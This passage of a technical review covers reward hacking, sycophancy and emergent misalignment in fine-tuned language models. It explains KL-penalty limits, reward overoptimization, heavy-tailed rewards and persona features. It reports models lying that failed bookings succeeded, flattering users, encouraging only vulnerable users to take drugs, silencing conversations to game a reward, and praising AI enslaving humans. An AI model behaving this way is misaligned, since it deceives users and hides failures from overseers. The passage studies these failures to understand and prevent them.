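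Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. The model encouraged users who wanted to take drugs or steal, and it agreed with extreme political views. When a travel booking failed, it either tried to talk the user out of the trip or reported that the booking had succeeded, which users rewarded because they couldn't see that it had failed.

The researchers then made the simulated users more realistic by having only 2% of them reward harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise these users from their descriptions and encouraged only them, giving everyone else appropriate advice. Standard tests for sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear, showed no difference between this model and the original.

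Attempts to fix the problem had mixed results. Adding safety examples made little difference, even when they made up 75% of the training data. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped. In the booking task, though, the model stopped lying but learned to discourage the booking instead. Williams and colleagues attribute the behaviour to imperfect feedback and expect better training algorithms to make the behaviour more effective. Their users were all simulated, and they concede that some of the reactions were unrealistic.

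### From a slight preference to constant agreement

The tilted distribution shows how a mild preference for agreement can turn into sycophancy. Let $a$ be the share of the model's answers that agree with the user, and let $\lambda=1/\beta$, so that a larger $\lambda$ means a weaker KL penalty. If $\bar r_A$ is the average reward for agreeing answers and $\bar r_D$ the average for all others, then

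$$\frac{da}{d\lambda}=a(1-a)(\bar r_A-\bar r_D).$$

Agreement increases whenever agreeing answers earn more on average, however small the difference.

Suppose 40% of a base model's answers agree with the user, and users approve of 60% of agreeing answers and 50% of the rest, with little else affecting their ratings. Among the answers that users approved, 44% agree with them. A designer reading these would notice only slightly more agreement than usual. Yet ideal training with a reward of 1 for approval and 0 otherwise would raise agreement to 64% at $\beta=0.1$ and to 83% at $\beta=0.05$. The preference for agreement is a flaw in the reward, but weak control causes the jump from 44% to 83%.

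On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (April 2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

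OpenAI published a longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, on 2 May. It had combined several changes that each looked beneficial, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that together these changes had weakened the main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It thought the user ratings had probably made the sycophancy worse, because they can favour agreeable answers. ChatGPT's memory of past conversations also seemed to worsen the effect in some cases.

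Before the release, some of OpenAI's expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. But its standard evaluations looked good, a trial with a small number of users suggested that people liked the update, and no test in the release process measured sycophancy specifically. OpenAI released the update and later called that decision a mistake. The trial was a particularly poor safeguard because it measured much the same thing as the new reward, namely whether users liked the answers.

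### Weak control or a flawed reward?

A flawed reward is enough to explain most of these results. The false booking confirmations would have been rewarded even if the model had controlled the users' ratings completely, because the users couldn't see that the booking had failed. In *Moloch's Bargain*, a majority vote of 20 people removed much of the luck in individual reactions, and the audience had no particular reason to check the facts. The clearest evidence comes from Wen and colleagues, who largely removed the misleading behaviour by correcting the reward.

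The model that targeted 2% of users had more control than Johnston's author of persuasive books, because it could tell what kind of user it had. If it had been unable to tell users apart, encouraging drug use would have pleased that 2% and put off many of the rest, and training would have discouraged it. Williams and colleagues similarly point out that a model can exploit only the weaknesses that paid evaluators share on average, because it usually has no information about them. Weak control can therefore protect a vulnerable minority while making the model more likely to exploit weaknesses that almost everyone has.

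The gap between reply selection and imitation in the British experiments is the best candidate for a weak-control effect. The model that selected replies predicted an average change in opinion, which removes much of the effect of luck, whereas imitation fully counted dialogues as successes even when they happened to involve persuadable people. This would explain why selection worked and imitation did not, but so would the different sources of the replies.

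The GPT-4o update fits both explanations. OpenAI described a flawed reward. Weak control would help explain why changes that looked harmless individually had such a large effect together. OpenAI did not publish the figures needed to tell the two explanations apart, such as how often the old model's best-rated answers were sycophantic.

Researchers could make that comparison with data they already collect. They would measure what share of the outputs people approved of before training were false or sycophantic, and compare it with the trained model's rate. The upper limit of 3.3% for Qwen's disinformation is a crude version of this test. Qwen appears to have exceeded it after a single round of imitation, which should have preserved the mix of past successes even when luck affected them. If the excess is real, it came from what Qwen generalised from its training examples, not from weak control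 over the audience.

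## Does a penalty for leaving the original model limit the damage?

Developers usually rely on the KL penalty to limit the damage from a flawed reward or weak control. In training, they normally use a proxy reward, a measurable substitute for what the designer wants. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) explains that a high proxy score goes with real quality early in training, but that strong optimisation pushes the model towards text unlike the examples used to build the proxy. Developers hope that keeping the model near the base model will prevent this, so that the errors in the proxy stay harmless. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the KL penalty as the most popular safeguard of this kind as of 2026, though some developers have dropped it.

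Keeping the tuned model very close to the base model does limit the damage. If the KL divergence between them is $D$ nats (the unit when using natural logarithms), the frequency of any feature of the output can differ by at most $\sqrt{D/2}$. At 0.02 nats, that is ten percentage points, so a designer who can predict the base model's behavior can predict the tuned model's fairly well. At 2 nats, the limit is 100 percentage points, which rules nothing out.

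A rare output can become much more frequent with even less divergence from the base model. Suppose the base model writes something harmful once in a million attempts. A tuned model 0.1 nats away could write it 1.2% of the time, one at 1 nat 9.5% of the time, and one at 10 nats 76% of the time. The model whose books were 94% truisms was only about 6.3 nats from its base model. At distances like these, the penalty helps only if training uses the allowed divergence for real improvements.

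### How far can training go?

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how quickly a proxy reward becomes unreliable as a language model is optimised against it. Collecting enough human judgements would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with six billion parameters instead, which they called the gold model. For each of 100,000 pairs of answers, the label marked the answer that the gold model scored higher. They trained smaller reward models on most of these labels, then optimised a language model against the smaller models and tracked how the gold model scored its answers.

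They optimised in two ways. One was reinforcement learning, and the other was best-of-$n$ sampling, which generates $n$ answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Under both methods the gold score rose at first and then fell, while the proxy score kept climbing. With $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the gains in gold score closely followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d\,(a-b\,d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(a-b\ln d).$$

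The constants $a$ and $b$ depend on the reward model, and a larger $b$ means an earlier and steeper decline. In the first formula, the gold score peaks at $d=a/(2b)$ and returns to its starting value at twice that distance, where the KL divergence is four times as large. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using data up to $n=1{,}000$, or about 6 nats, and it then correctly predicted the scores up to $n=60{,}000$, or about 10 nats.

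Larger reward models and more comparisons made the decline milder, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models hardly beat chance. A larger language model started from a higher score and gained less, but its score peaked at almost the same distance from the original model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods that train directly on preferences without a separate reward model, which suggests that removing the reward model doesn't remove the problem.

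At any given distance from the starting model, the gold score was the same with the KL penalty as without it. The penalty only made training settle closer to that model, much as stopping early would have done. Gao and colleagues warned that this finding might be sensitive to their training settings. They also found that reinforcement learning moves the model much further from its start than best-of-$n$ sampling does for the same improvement, so no single KL limit in nats is safe for every method.

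A designer who plans to stop at the peak needs to know where it is. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, relate it to the amount of preference data. In their mathematical model, the true quality of each possible answer is an independent draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, and any given prompt makes a share $p$ of the answers relevant. If the designer has $M$ comparisons and lets the tuned model move $K$ nats from the base model, the average gain in quality satisfies

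$$\text{gain}\le\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2pM)\}}.$$

Both limits follow from the fact that the best of $N$ draws from a normal distribution lies about $\sigma\sqrt{2\ln N}$ above the average. Moving $K$ nats from the original model gains about as much as picking the best of $e^K$ random answers. The data impose a separate limit because $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ answers, of which about $2pM$ suit the prompt. The comparisons give no information about any other answer, so even a perfect learner can do no better than pick the best of those $2pM$.

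The divergence budget $K$ should therefore grow like $\ln(pM)$. A smaller budget leaves some of the information the designer has collected unused, while a larger one lets the model fit differences in score that the data don't support. Ten times as many comparisons justify raising the budget by only 2.3 nats. If the number of relevant comparisons, $pM$, increases from a thousand to a million, the upper limit on the gain rises from 3.9 to 5.4 standard deviations, or by 38%.

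To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. They collected 600 answers to each of 1,000 prompts, paired them, and trained proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. They then generated 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts and looked for the highest gold score achievable with each proxy, using best-of-$n$ sampling or an approximation of the tilted distribution.

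For the smallest proxy with best-of-$n$ sampling, $\sqrt{\ln M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak score, $\ln M$ explained 99.0%, $\sqrt M$ explained 80.3% and $M$ explained 57.1%. The experiment clearly shows that returns to data diminish quickly, but it hardly separates the first two formulas. With noisy labels, about a third of which contradicted the gold model's scores, $\ln M$ fitted the smallest proxy slightly better. For the larger proxies, $\sqrt{\ln M}$ fitted better when the labels were clean.

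This gives a designer a rule for adjusting the budget as she collects data, but not a starting value, because she doesn't know $p$. In the theory, the gain levels off, whereas Gao and colleagues saw it fall. The ideal proxy in the proof gives an average score to any answer the comparisons don't cover, while a real reward model may give it a very high one. Both groups used a gold model instead of people, so their curves leave out cases in which people approve of something the designer doesn't want. Aouad and colleagues reweighted a fixed pool of answers instead of training a language model, which could find answers outside the pool.

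### Rewards with extreme errors

That theory assumes a normal distribution, which makes extreme scores very rare. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that a KL penalty can fail completely without an assumption like this. Its theorems concern heavy-tailed rewards, for which the probability of a score above $t$ falls more slowly than any exponential as $t$ grows.

Suppose that the base model's reward exceeds $t$ with probability $1/t^2$, for every $t$ above 1. The average reward is 2. One output in 100 million scores above 10,000, and those outputs average 20,000. Now suppose that tuning makes them occur once in a thousand outputs and leaves the rest of the distribution in its old proportions. The average reward becomes

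$$0.001\times20{,}000+0.999\times2\approx22,$$

and the KL divergence from the base model is

$$0.001\ln\frac{0.001}{0.00000001}+0.999\ln0.999\approx0.0105.$$

The average reward has risen elevenfold with a divergence of about a hundredth of a nat. Even rarer outputs can produce the same rise with less divergence. If outputs that score above a million occur once in 100,000 attempts, the average is again about 22, but the divergence is only 0.00015 nats.

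Kwa and colleagues prove that, for every heavy-tailed reward, a model can reach any average reward, however high, while staying arbitrarily close to the base model. The tilted distribution doesn't exist in this case, because its weights have an infinite total and can't be scaled into probabilities. With a light-tailed reward, by contrast, a small divergence allows only a small gain. If scores above $t$ had probability $e^{-t/2}$, which also gives an average of 2, a model 0.0105 nats from the base model could raise the average only to about 2.3.

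Kwa and colleagues write the proxy reward as true quality plus an error. If the error has a heavy tail and quality doesn't, almost all of the most extreme scores are due to error. The proxy reward can then grow without limit while quality stays no better than the base model's. They call this catastrophic Goodhart. "Catastrophic" refers to the failure of the optimisation, since 999 of every 1,000 outputs in the example still come from the old distribution. The amount of harm depends on what the remaining output does.

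They also prove that if quality and error are independent and both light-tailed, and quality has no upper limit, weakening the penalty can make average quality arbitrarily high. Under slightly stronger conditions, the outcome depends on heavy or light tails in the same way when the designer keeps only outputs whose proxy reward exceeds a rising threshold, so the problem doesn't come from KL divergence alone.

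Kwa and colleagues tested which case applies to two real reward models, one based on Pythia with 1.4 billion parameters and Starling with seven billion. They used both models to score 30,000 strings of random tokens, and used Starling to score 16,000 strings written by Meta's Llama 2. The scores looked light-tailed, except for Starling's scores on the random strings, which were ambiguous.

Random samples rarely reach the far end of a distribution, so the researchers also searched directly for strings that would score highly with Starling. The best strings they found had modest scores, and Llama was extremely unlikely to write them. A model that produced the best one 1% of the time would diverge from Llama by more than 13 nats, but its average reward would rise by less than 0.03. The search covered a tiny part of the possible strings, so it may have missed some that score higher or that Llama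 is more likely to write. The reward models tested are also old now.

Under the reassuring theorem, the gold scores that Gao and colleagues measured should have kept rising, so light tails alone don't explain why proxies fail in practice. Kwa and colleagues suspect that error and quality aren't independent. In their example, quality follows a standard normal distribution, and the proxy scores very good and very bad answers correctly but makes random errors on middling ones. These errors have light tails and average zero at every level of quality. But as the designer demands higher proxy scores, a growing share of the answers that qualify are middling ones with large errors, and the average quality of the qualifying answers falls back to the base model's.

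A designer can rule out the most extreme failures by capping the reward. With a cap of 100 in the example above, making outputs that would otherwise score above 10,000 occur one time in a thousand adds only about 0.1 to the average. But a cap can itself be a flaw, as in Kwa and colleagues' example of a stock-trading system, which would have no reason to avoid a ruinous loss if the cap made it count the same as a moderate one. A cap also doesn't prevent ordinary failures such as the truisms, which earned a reward of only 1. *Best-of-Tails* (2026) analyses rewards between 0 and 1 and finds that the outcome still depends on how the base model's outputs are distributed near the maximum reward.

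Another remedy is to measure distance differently, for example with the chi-squared divergence, which set the limit on change in Russo's theorem about success conditioning. This divergence is about 100 in both versions of the example, so moving to rarer outputs no longer reduces the measured distance. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) proves that a fixed limit on Rényi divergence, which is closely related to chi-squared, prevents unlimited growth of the proxy reward for many heavy-tailed distributions, though the theorem doesn't cover tails as heavy as $1/t^2$.

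### When the proxy only correlates with the goal

Most designers can't describe the errors in their proxy well enough to use these theorems, but they may still know that the proxy works tolerably well on ordinary behaviour. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) builds on this knowledge, requiring only that the proxy and the true reward have a positive correlation, $r$, over what the base model does. It defines reward hacking as a model optimised for the proxy earning less true reward than the base model did.

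In one of their simulations, a few self-driving cars share a road with human drivers. Average speed is a sensible proxy for short journey times, because higher speeds go with shorter journey times in normal traffic. When trained to maximise average speed, the self-driving cars block the ramps onto the motorway, so cars already on the motorway move freely while those on the ramps wait indefinitely. Human drivers hardly ever stop on a ramp for good, so the original correlation did not reveal this problem.

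Their main theorem says how much movement a given correlation can support. Measure each reward from its average under the base model, in units of its standard deviation there. The proxy is then $r$ times the true reward plus a remainder that has no correlation with the true reward and a standard deviation of $\sqrt{1-r^2}$. When a model moves by a chi-squared divergence of $\chi^2$, the average of any quantity changes by at most its standard deviation times $\sqrt{\chi^2}$. The remainder can therefore account for at most $\sqrt{(1-r^2)\chi^2}$ of the gain in proxy reward, $\tilde G$, and the rest must come from the true gain, $G$:

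$$G\ge\frac1r\left(\tilde G-\sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right).$$

Suppose the correlation is 0.8 and tuning raises the proxy reward by one standard deviation. If the tuned model's chi-squared divergence from the original is 2, the true reward has risen by at least 0.19 standard deviations. If the divergence is 5, the true reward may have fallen by as much as 0.43 standard deviations. The designer can calculate this bound from the proxy alone if she knows the correlation.

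Chi-squared divergence suits this purpose because it increases much more than KL divergence when a model makes a rare output common. The model that wrote 94% truisms was between eight and nine times as far from the base model as the one that reproduced the mix of past persuasive books when measured by KL divergence, but about 95 times as far when measured by chi-squared.

In tasks with many steps, a penalty can apply to changes in the model's choices in each situation or to changes in how often it ends up in each situation. In a simulation of diabetes care by Laidlaw and colleagues, a model that gives slightly less insulin at each step makes almost the same choices as the base model, but the patient's blood sugar gradually moves far outside the healthy range. They prove that limiting only changes in the choices can't, in general, guarantee anything about the true reward.

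The researchers tested both ideas on five tasks. The table gives the median true reward over five training runs, where higher is better. The two penalty columns use the best strength they found for each.

| Task | Base model | Proxy, no penalty | KL penalty on choices | Chi-squared penalty on situations and choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 |
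| Diabetes care (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 |

Without a penalty, training on the proxy did worse than the base model on every task. An ordinary KL penalty prevented most of the damage, but barely improved on the base model in pandemic policy and diabetes care. Penalising changes in the situations the model encounters made real improvement possible. The two ways of applying a penalty are equivalent for the chatbot, because its whole reply counts as one step. The chi-squared penalty scored slightly higher than KL on the chatbot, but the difference is smaller than the variation between runs with the KL penalty. The case for replacing KL in today's chatbots therefore rests more on the theory than on this experiment. Replacing it should matter more for systems that hold long conversations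 or use tools.

The bound requires a correlation, which the heavy-tailed reward in the earlier example doesn't have because its variance is infinite. The bound also doesn't cover a model that does things the base model never does. It can show that the true reward hasn't fallen, but it doesn't guarantee that any tuned model will improve on the base model. In the experiments, the researchers used the true reward to choose the best strength for each penalty, which a designer without access to the true reward couldn't do.

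Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, address part of this. They train the model against the worst true reward that has the assumed correlation with the proxy. In the same units as before, this worst case is

$$G\ge r\,\tilde G-\sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2-\tilde G^2}.$$

With a correlation of 0.8, a proxy gain of one standard deviation and a chi-squared divergence of 2, it guarantees a gain of 0.20 instead of 0.19. The improvement is larger when the model achieves the same proxy gain with less divergence. At a divergence of 1, the guarantee is 0.8 instead of 0.5.

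On versions of the same five tasks, the new method did better than the old one in the worst case and remained competitive on the actual true reward. Part of the old method's weakness came from the neural network it uses to estimate the divergence. The network had received too little training, so the tuned model sometimes entered situations that the base model never visited. Even a high correlation doesn't limit how bad the true reward can be there, and Liu and colleagues had to leave such cases out of their worst-case scores. They also found no principled way to choose $r$. They searched for values and settled on a range from 0.3 for traffic to 0.9 for diabetes care, and a designer who assumes too high a correlation gets a guarantee that doesn't hold.

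Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, try to keep the model where the proxy is accurate, even if that is far from the base model. They argue that a proxy's errors often form sharp peaks. For example, a language model acting as judge may give a wrong answer a high score because of its formatting. Penalising steep gradients during training steers the model away from such peaks, and in their experiments this worked better than a KL penalty. Their proof assumes continuous actions, whereas text consists of discrete tokens, and it doesn't rule out broad regions where the proxy is consistently wrong. If a designer stops anchoring the model to the base model, she also loses her starting point for forecasts.

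### An imitator as the anchor

A penalty for leaving the base model protects the designer only if staying near the base model is safe. The usual reason for trusting the base model is that it imitates people who wouldn't do certain things. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* that this reason doesn't justify trusting a model tuned to stay near the base model.

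One difficulty is that KL divergence doesn't behave like distance on a map, where two towns close to a third must be close to each other. Suppose the trusted people never take a certain action, and the imitator takes it once in a thousand opportunities. The KL divergence from the people to the imitator is about 0.001, so the imitator seems very accurate. A tuned model that behaves exactly like the imitator has zero divergence from it but infinite divergence from the people, because it sometimes does what they never do.

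Reinforcement learning can then make the action common. Taking it every time means a KL divergence of 6.9 nats from the original model, which is within the range that Gao and colleagues explored. The theorem on merging of opinions doesn't rule this out, because training can multiply a probability by a thousand and so make even a small remaining difference large.

Cohen and colleagues argue that a careful imitator can't avoid leaving such probabilities in place. They consider an ideal Bayesian learner that includes every hypothesis a computer program could express and halves a hypothesis's initial weight for each extra bit its program needs. One of these hypotheses best describes how people behave, and another is identical except that people switch to maximising reward once some event has happened. Both predict the data from before the event equally well, so no amount of that data can lower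 the odds of the second hypothesis relative to the first.

If the clause takes 20 bits, that version has about a millionth of the original's weight. A tuned model can switch to it after the event by adding about 14 nats, once, to its KL divergence from the imitator, and can then maximise reward without adding more. By the paper's first theorem, after any unprecedented event, some model earns nearly the highest possible reward while keeping its KL divergence from the imitator within a fixed limit. That limit depends on how simply a program can describe the event, the reward and the level of reward to reach, but not on how safely the people behaved or how long the model goes on acting.

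More data help only by leaving fewer simple events that have never happened. Cohen and colleagues prove that this happens extremely slowly, with the complexity of the simplest event yet to happen growing more slowly than any computable function that increases without limit. They compare the problem to that of self-driving car developers, who keep encountering road conditions that are missing from enormous datasets.

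The theorem is a warning only if near-maximal reward is dangerous, for instance because the surest way to get it is to seize control of the reward. The learner is also idealised, and nobody could run it. Cohen and colleagues reply that it stands for very careful and open-minded reasoning, so its failure should worry anyone who hopes that better prediction will make the anchor safe. They don't think KL divergence is a particularly bad choice, since it at least prevents any outcome to which the imitator gives zero probability. Limiting the total change in probability instead would let training give all the added probability to actions that maximise reward, even if the imitator were perfect.

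To see whether something similar happens in practice, the researchers set up conversations between a teacher and a student. Mixtral, an open model from Mistral, wrote the student's lines without any tuning. A tuned agent based on Mixtral wrote the teacher's lines and earned more reward when a small sentiment model scored the student's replies as more positive. The researchers fixed the agent's KL budget at 10 or 20 nats for the whole 256-token conversation.

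The agent learned to say nothing, because an empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned 0.5, and many empty replies fit into one conversation. When allowed 20 nats of divergence from the original model, the agent used much of that allowance early on to establish the silence, and continuing it then added almost no divergence. It also switched from double to single spacing, which made room for more replies. With 10 nats it did the same less consistently. Mixtral had presumably seen few lessons in which a teacher kept answering a student with silence, but once a few blank lines had appeared, it tended to predict more of them.

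When conversations were longer but the total divergence budget was the same, the agent with 10 nats stayed silent about as often as before, and the agent with 20 nats did so more often. A low divergence per token can therefore be misleading, because most of the divergence may occur when the model enters a pattern, and staying in it may add little. In comparisons of transcripts, GPT-3.5 rated the untuned teacher better than the 10-nat agent in 85% of pairs and better than the 20-nat agent in 89%.

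The experiment supports only part of the theory. Silence is simple, but not because it maximises reward, and Mixtral is not an ideal Bayesian. The researchers did only seven training runs and discarded one in which the agent had earned much less reward. Imperfect control, in Johnston's sense, could also explain the result. The teacher has imperfect control because it doesn't write the student's replies, and neutral silences may have been more dependable than conversation. The penalty did not stop the agent from finding that strategy at either budget.

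Cohen and colleagues propose a more cautious imitator as the anchor. It keeps a set of hypotheses that remain plausible given the data and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. If three plausible hypotheses give an action probabilities of 1%, 0.1% and zero, the action gets zero. These lowest probabilities usually add up to less than one, and with the remaining probability the imitator asks a person for help.

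If the true description of the trusted people is in the set, the cautious imitator never gives an action more probability than they do. Any limit on a tuned model's KL divergence from the imitator therefore also limits its divergence from the people themselves, and an action that they would never take stays impossible. The imitator's requests for help also become rare over time. However, the model may sometimes refuse to act, people must remain available, and keeping the model close to human behaviour may limit how far it can surpass human performance. Nobody has yet found a practical way to build such an imitator. Training several ordinary models and using the lowest probability that any of them gives an action might be a start, but Cohen and colleagues hesitate to recommend it where a catastrophe is possible, because the models could all miss the same hypothesis.

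## Why does narrow fine-tuning change behaviour elsewhere?

A KL penalty limits how much training changes a model's behaviour on the training prompts. Users will send the finished model many other prompts, and its behaviour on those depends on how it generalises from the training examples. The designer's control is therefore imperfect in the wider sense, because she can choose every example but can't determine what the model learns from them.

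### Rules that fit the training equally well

The agent that walked past the coin comes from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021). The researchers trained it on CoinRun, a video game with computer-generated levels, so it could not succeed by memorising a few of them. The agent starts on the left, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward for reaching the coin, which in training was always at the right-hand end. When the coin was elsewhere, the agent usually still ran to the right-hand end, avoiding obstacles as skilfully as before, so it had apparently learned to move right.

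Langosco and colleagues define goal misgeneralisation as a failure in which a system keeps its abilities in a new setting but uses them to pursue something other than the intended goal. An agent that simply gets stuck has a failure of capability instead. To separate the two formally, they compare the probability of the agent's path, $\tau$, under two explanations. $p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)$ is the average probability of that path over agents pursuing various rewards, and $p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)$ is the average over fixed patterns of behaviour with no goal. Goal misgeneralisation has occurred if the agent earns little reward in the new setting and, on average, $p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)>p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)$.

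A model can capably pursue the wrong goal after training only if the training was varied enough to produce robust abilities and some other goal was correlated with the intended one during training but not afterwards. Most realistic tasks meet both conditions. Whether the model learns the wrong goal depends largely on which goal is easier to learn. In CoinRun, placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels made the agent much more likely to pursue the coin.

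The two goals don't have to match perfectly in training. In another game, an agent earned a reward for each chest it opened, and each chest used up a key. Training had twice as many chests as keys, so keys were always worth collecting. When the researchers instead provided twice as many keys as chests, the agent routinely gathered every key before opening the remaining chests, although the spare keys were useless.

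Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, extend the idea to any system that learns. Two versions of a model can do equally well on the training data but behave differently elsewhere, and which one training produces depends on the model's built-in tendencies and on chance. In one example, they showed Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, ten dialogues in which a computer asked for the values of two unknowns and then evaluated an expression. When asked to evaluate 6 + 2, Gopher replied "What's 6?", even though the instructions told it to give the answer once it knew all the values. It had apparently learned to always ask a question first.

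### Insecure code and hostile answers

The agent and Gopher both went wrong on tasks much like the ones they had learned. *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) describes a change that extends to behaviour unlike the training task. The researchers first reported it in February 2025, after fine-tuning GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for help with code, each answered with code that had a security vulnerability and no mention of the flaw. As expected, the tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on new coding requests. But it also asserted that AI should enslave humans, praised Nazi ideology and suggested a hitman to a user who was fed up with her husband. The researchers call this emergent misalignment.

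To measure this misalignment, the researchers asked eight open-ended questions unrelated to code. Another model scored each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment with human values and for coherence, and coherent answers that scored below 30 for alignment counted as misaligned. The tuned model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, while the original GPT-4o never did. The rate depends heavily on the questions, and the researchers had selected these eight. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, notes that the rate was only 6% on 48 questions the original researchers had fixed in advance. The rate also depends on the model, and was about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1 and close to zero for weaker models.

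Betley and colleagues trained several other models for comparison. One, trained on secure code, showed no similar misalignment. Another learned to comply with harmful requests without becoming hostile in general. The insecure-code model usually still refused openly harmful requests, despite its broader misalignment. In the most informative comparison, the researchers kept the insecure code but changed the requests, so that the user asked for vulnerable code for a legitimate purpose such as teaching. The broad misalignment largely disappeared. Since the code was the same, its flaws alone can't explain the original result. The researchers suggest that the misalignment depends on the intention the assistant's answers seem to reveal.

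*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) later found that the stated legitimate purpose prevented most of this effect, but that in GPT-4.1 some of it remained under prompts that resembled the training data. GPT-4.1, trained on the version with legitimate requests, again showed almost no misalignment on ordinary questions. When the questions were rephrased to resemble the training requests, with a remark about preparing materials for a class and a note that the purpose was legitimate, 7.1% of its answers were misaligned. A model trained on secure code stayed near zero, and GPT-4o hardly changed, at 0.3%.

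Nadaf measured how the purpose of insecure code affected the first training step of a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters. The code pushed the model towards misaligned answers slightly harder when nobody had asked for the flaws than when the user had requested them for education. The difference was about 7% of the push that both versions shared, and an ordinary chat dataset pushed harder than either. After 375 steps, the difference was no longer visible in the model's answers. Between 1.8% and 5.2% were misaligned after training on plain insecure code, and between 4.5% and 8.0% after training on the educational version. Purpose clearly mattered in GPT-4o, but it may matter much less in smaller models.

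### Features that resemble characters

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI looked for the cause inside GPT-4o. They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal activity into many features, each tending to respond to a recognisable kind of text. From 2.1 million features, they selected a thousand that had become more active on the test questions after fine-tuning on bad answers. They then artificially strengthened each one in the original GPT-4o to see whether the model's answers became misaligned, and kept the ten with the strongest effects.

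The most powerful feature responds mainly to the speech of morally questionable characters, so the researchers named it the "toxic persona" feature. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o answer like a comically evil character, and weakening it in the misaligned models made them behave better. Several of the other nine features respond to sarcasm, including long satirical passages of bad advice.

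In Wang and colleagues' explanation, a model learns during pretraining to write in the voices of many different characters. Fine-tuning on bad answers then strengthens a character who would give them, because this makes those answers more probable. The model also acquires that character's manner and opinions on other subjects. On this view, emergent misalignment is a side effect of the easiest way to fit the training data, much as moving right was the easiest way to get the coin.

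The same researchers produced the effect with incorrect advice about health, law, car maintenance and several other subjects, and by using reinforcement learning to reward OpenAI's o3-mini for inaccurate answers. A reward is just a number, so the model can't have copied its hostility from text written by a misaligned model. When o3-mini reasoned before answering, it sometimes described itself as having a "bad boy persona". However, each dataset led to a different mix of bad behaviour, and no single feature reproduced any of these mixes. The insecure-code model was the least like the others.

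Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, repeated the analysis on four open models. About a fifth of the features they selected as promising could make a well-behaved model misaligned when strengthened. Features chosen at random from those that training had shifted almost never had this effect. In the largest model, strengthening one feature raised the rate of misaligned answers to 62%, compared with at most 35% from fine-tuning. Yet some of the features that caused misalignment most strongly did little to remove it from fine-tuned models. Producing a behaviour by strengthening a feature therefore doesn't show that fine-tuning produced it in the same way.

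Vetter and colleagues also searched a million web documents for the ones that most activated these features, and found stories of villains, domination and harmful power. If bad characters from pretraining cause the misalignment, fine-tuning on these documents should produce it too. It did not do so reliably, but fine-tuning on questions and answers that a model had written from the same content did. The misalignment seems to need text in which an assistant itself behaves badly, or perhaps some quality of model-written prose.

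Nadaf tested whether such a structure exists before fine-tuning. He had an untuned model read the same answers twice, once after the speaker was described as reckless and once after the speaker was described as careful. The resulting differences in the model's internal activity had much in common across four unrelated subjects, including code. When he added these differences to the untuned model's activity, up to 45.4% of its answers were misaligned. Blocking them throughout fine-tuning reduced misalignment from 27.7% to zero, whereas blocking an equally large random part of the model's activity changed nothing. But blocking the differences also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad behaviour, which would itself prevent any side effects of learning it. The experiment in which he added the differences is therefore better evidence for the persona account.

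A related explanation, which does not involve characters, is that a general change may fit the training data better than a narrow one. In a comment on the post *Narrow misalignment is hard, emergent misalignment is easy*, a co-author reports that changes making a model generally misaligned fit a set of bad medical advice better than changes confined to medicine. The co-author's intuition is that a confined change must include a way to recognise medical questions, and any imperfection in it reduces accuracy. A model that behaves badly everywhere does not need to recognise them. The training data contain no good answers to other questions, so training does not penalise the model for behaving badly there too.

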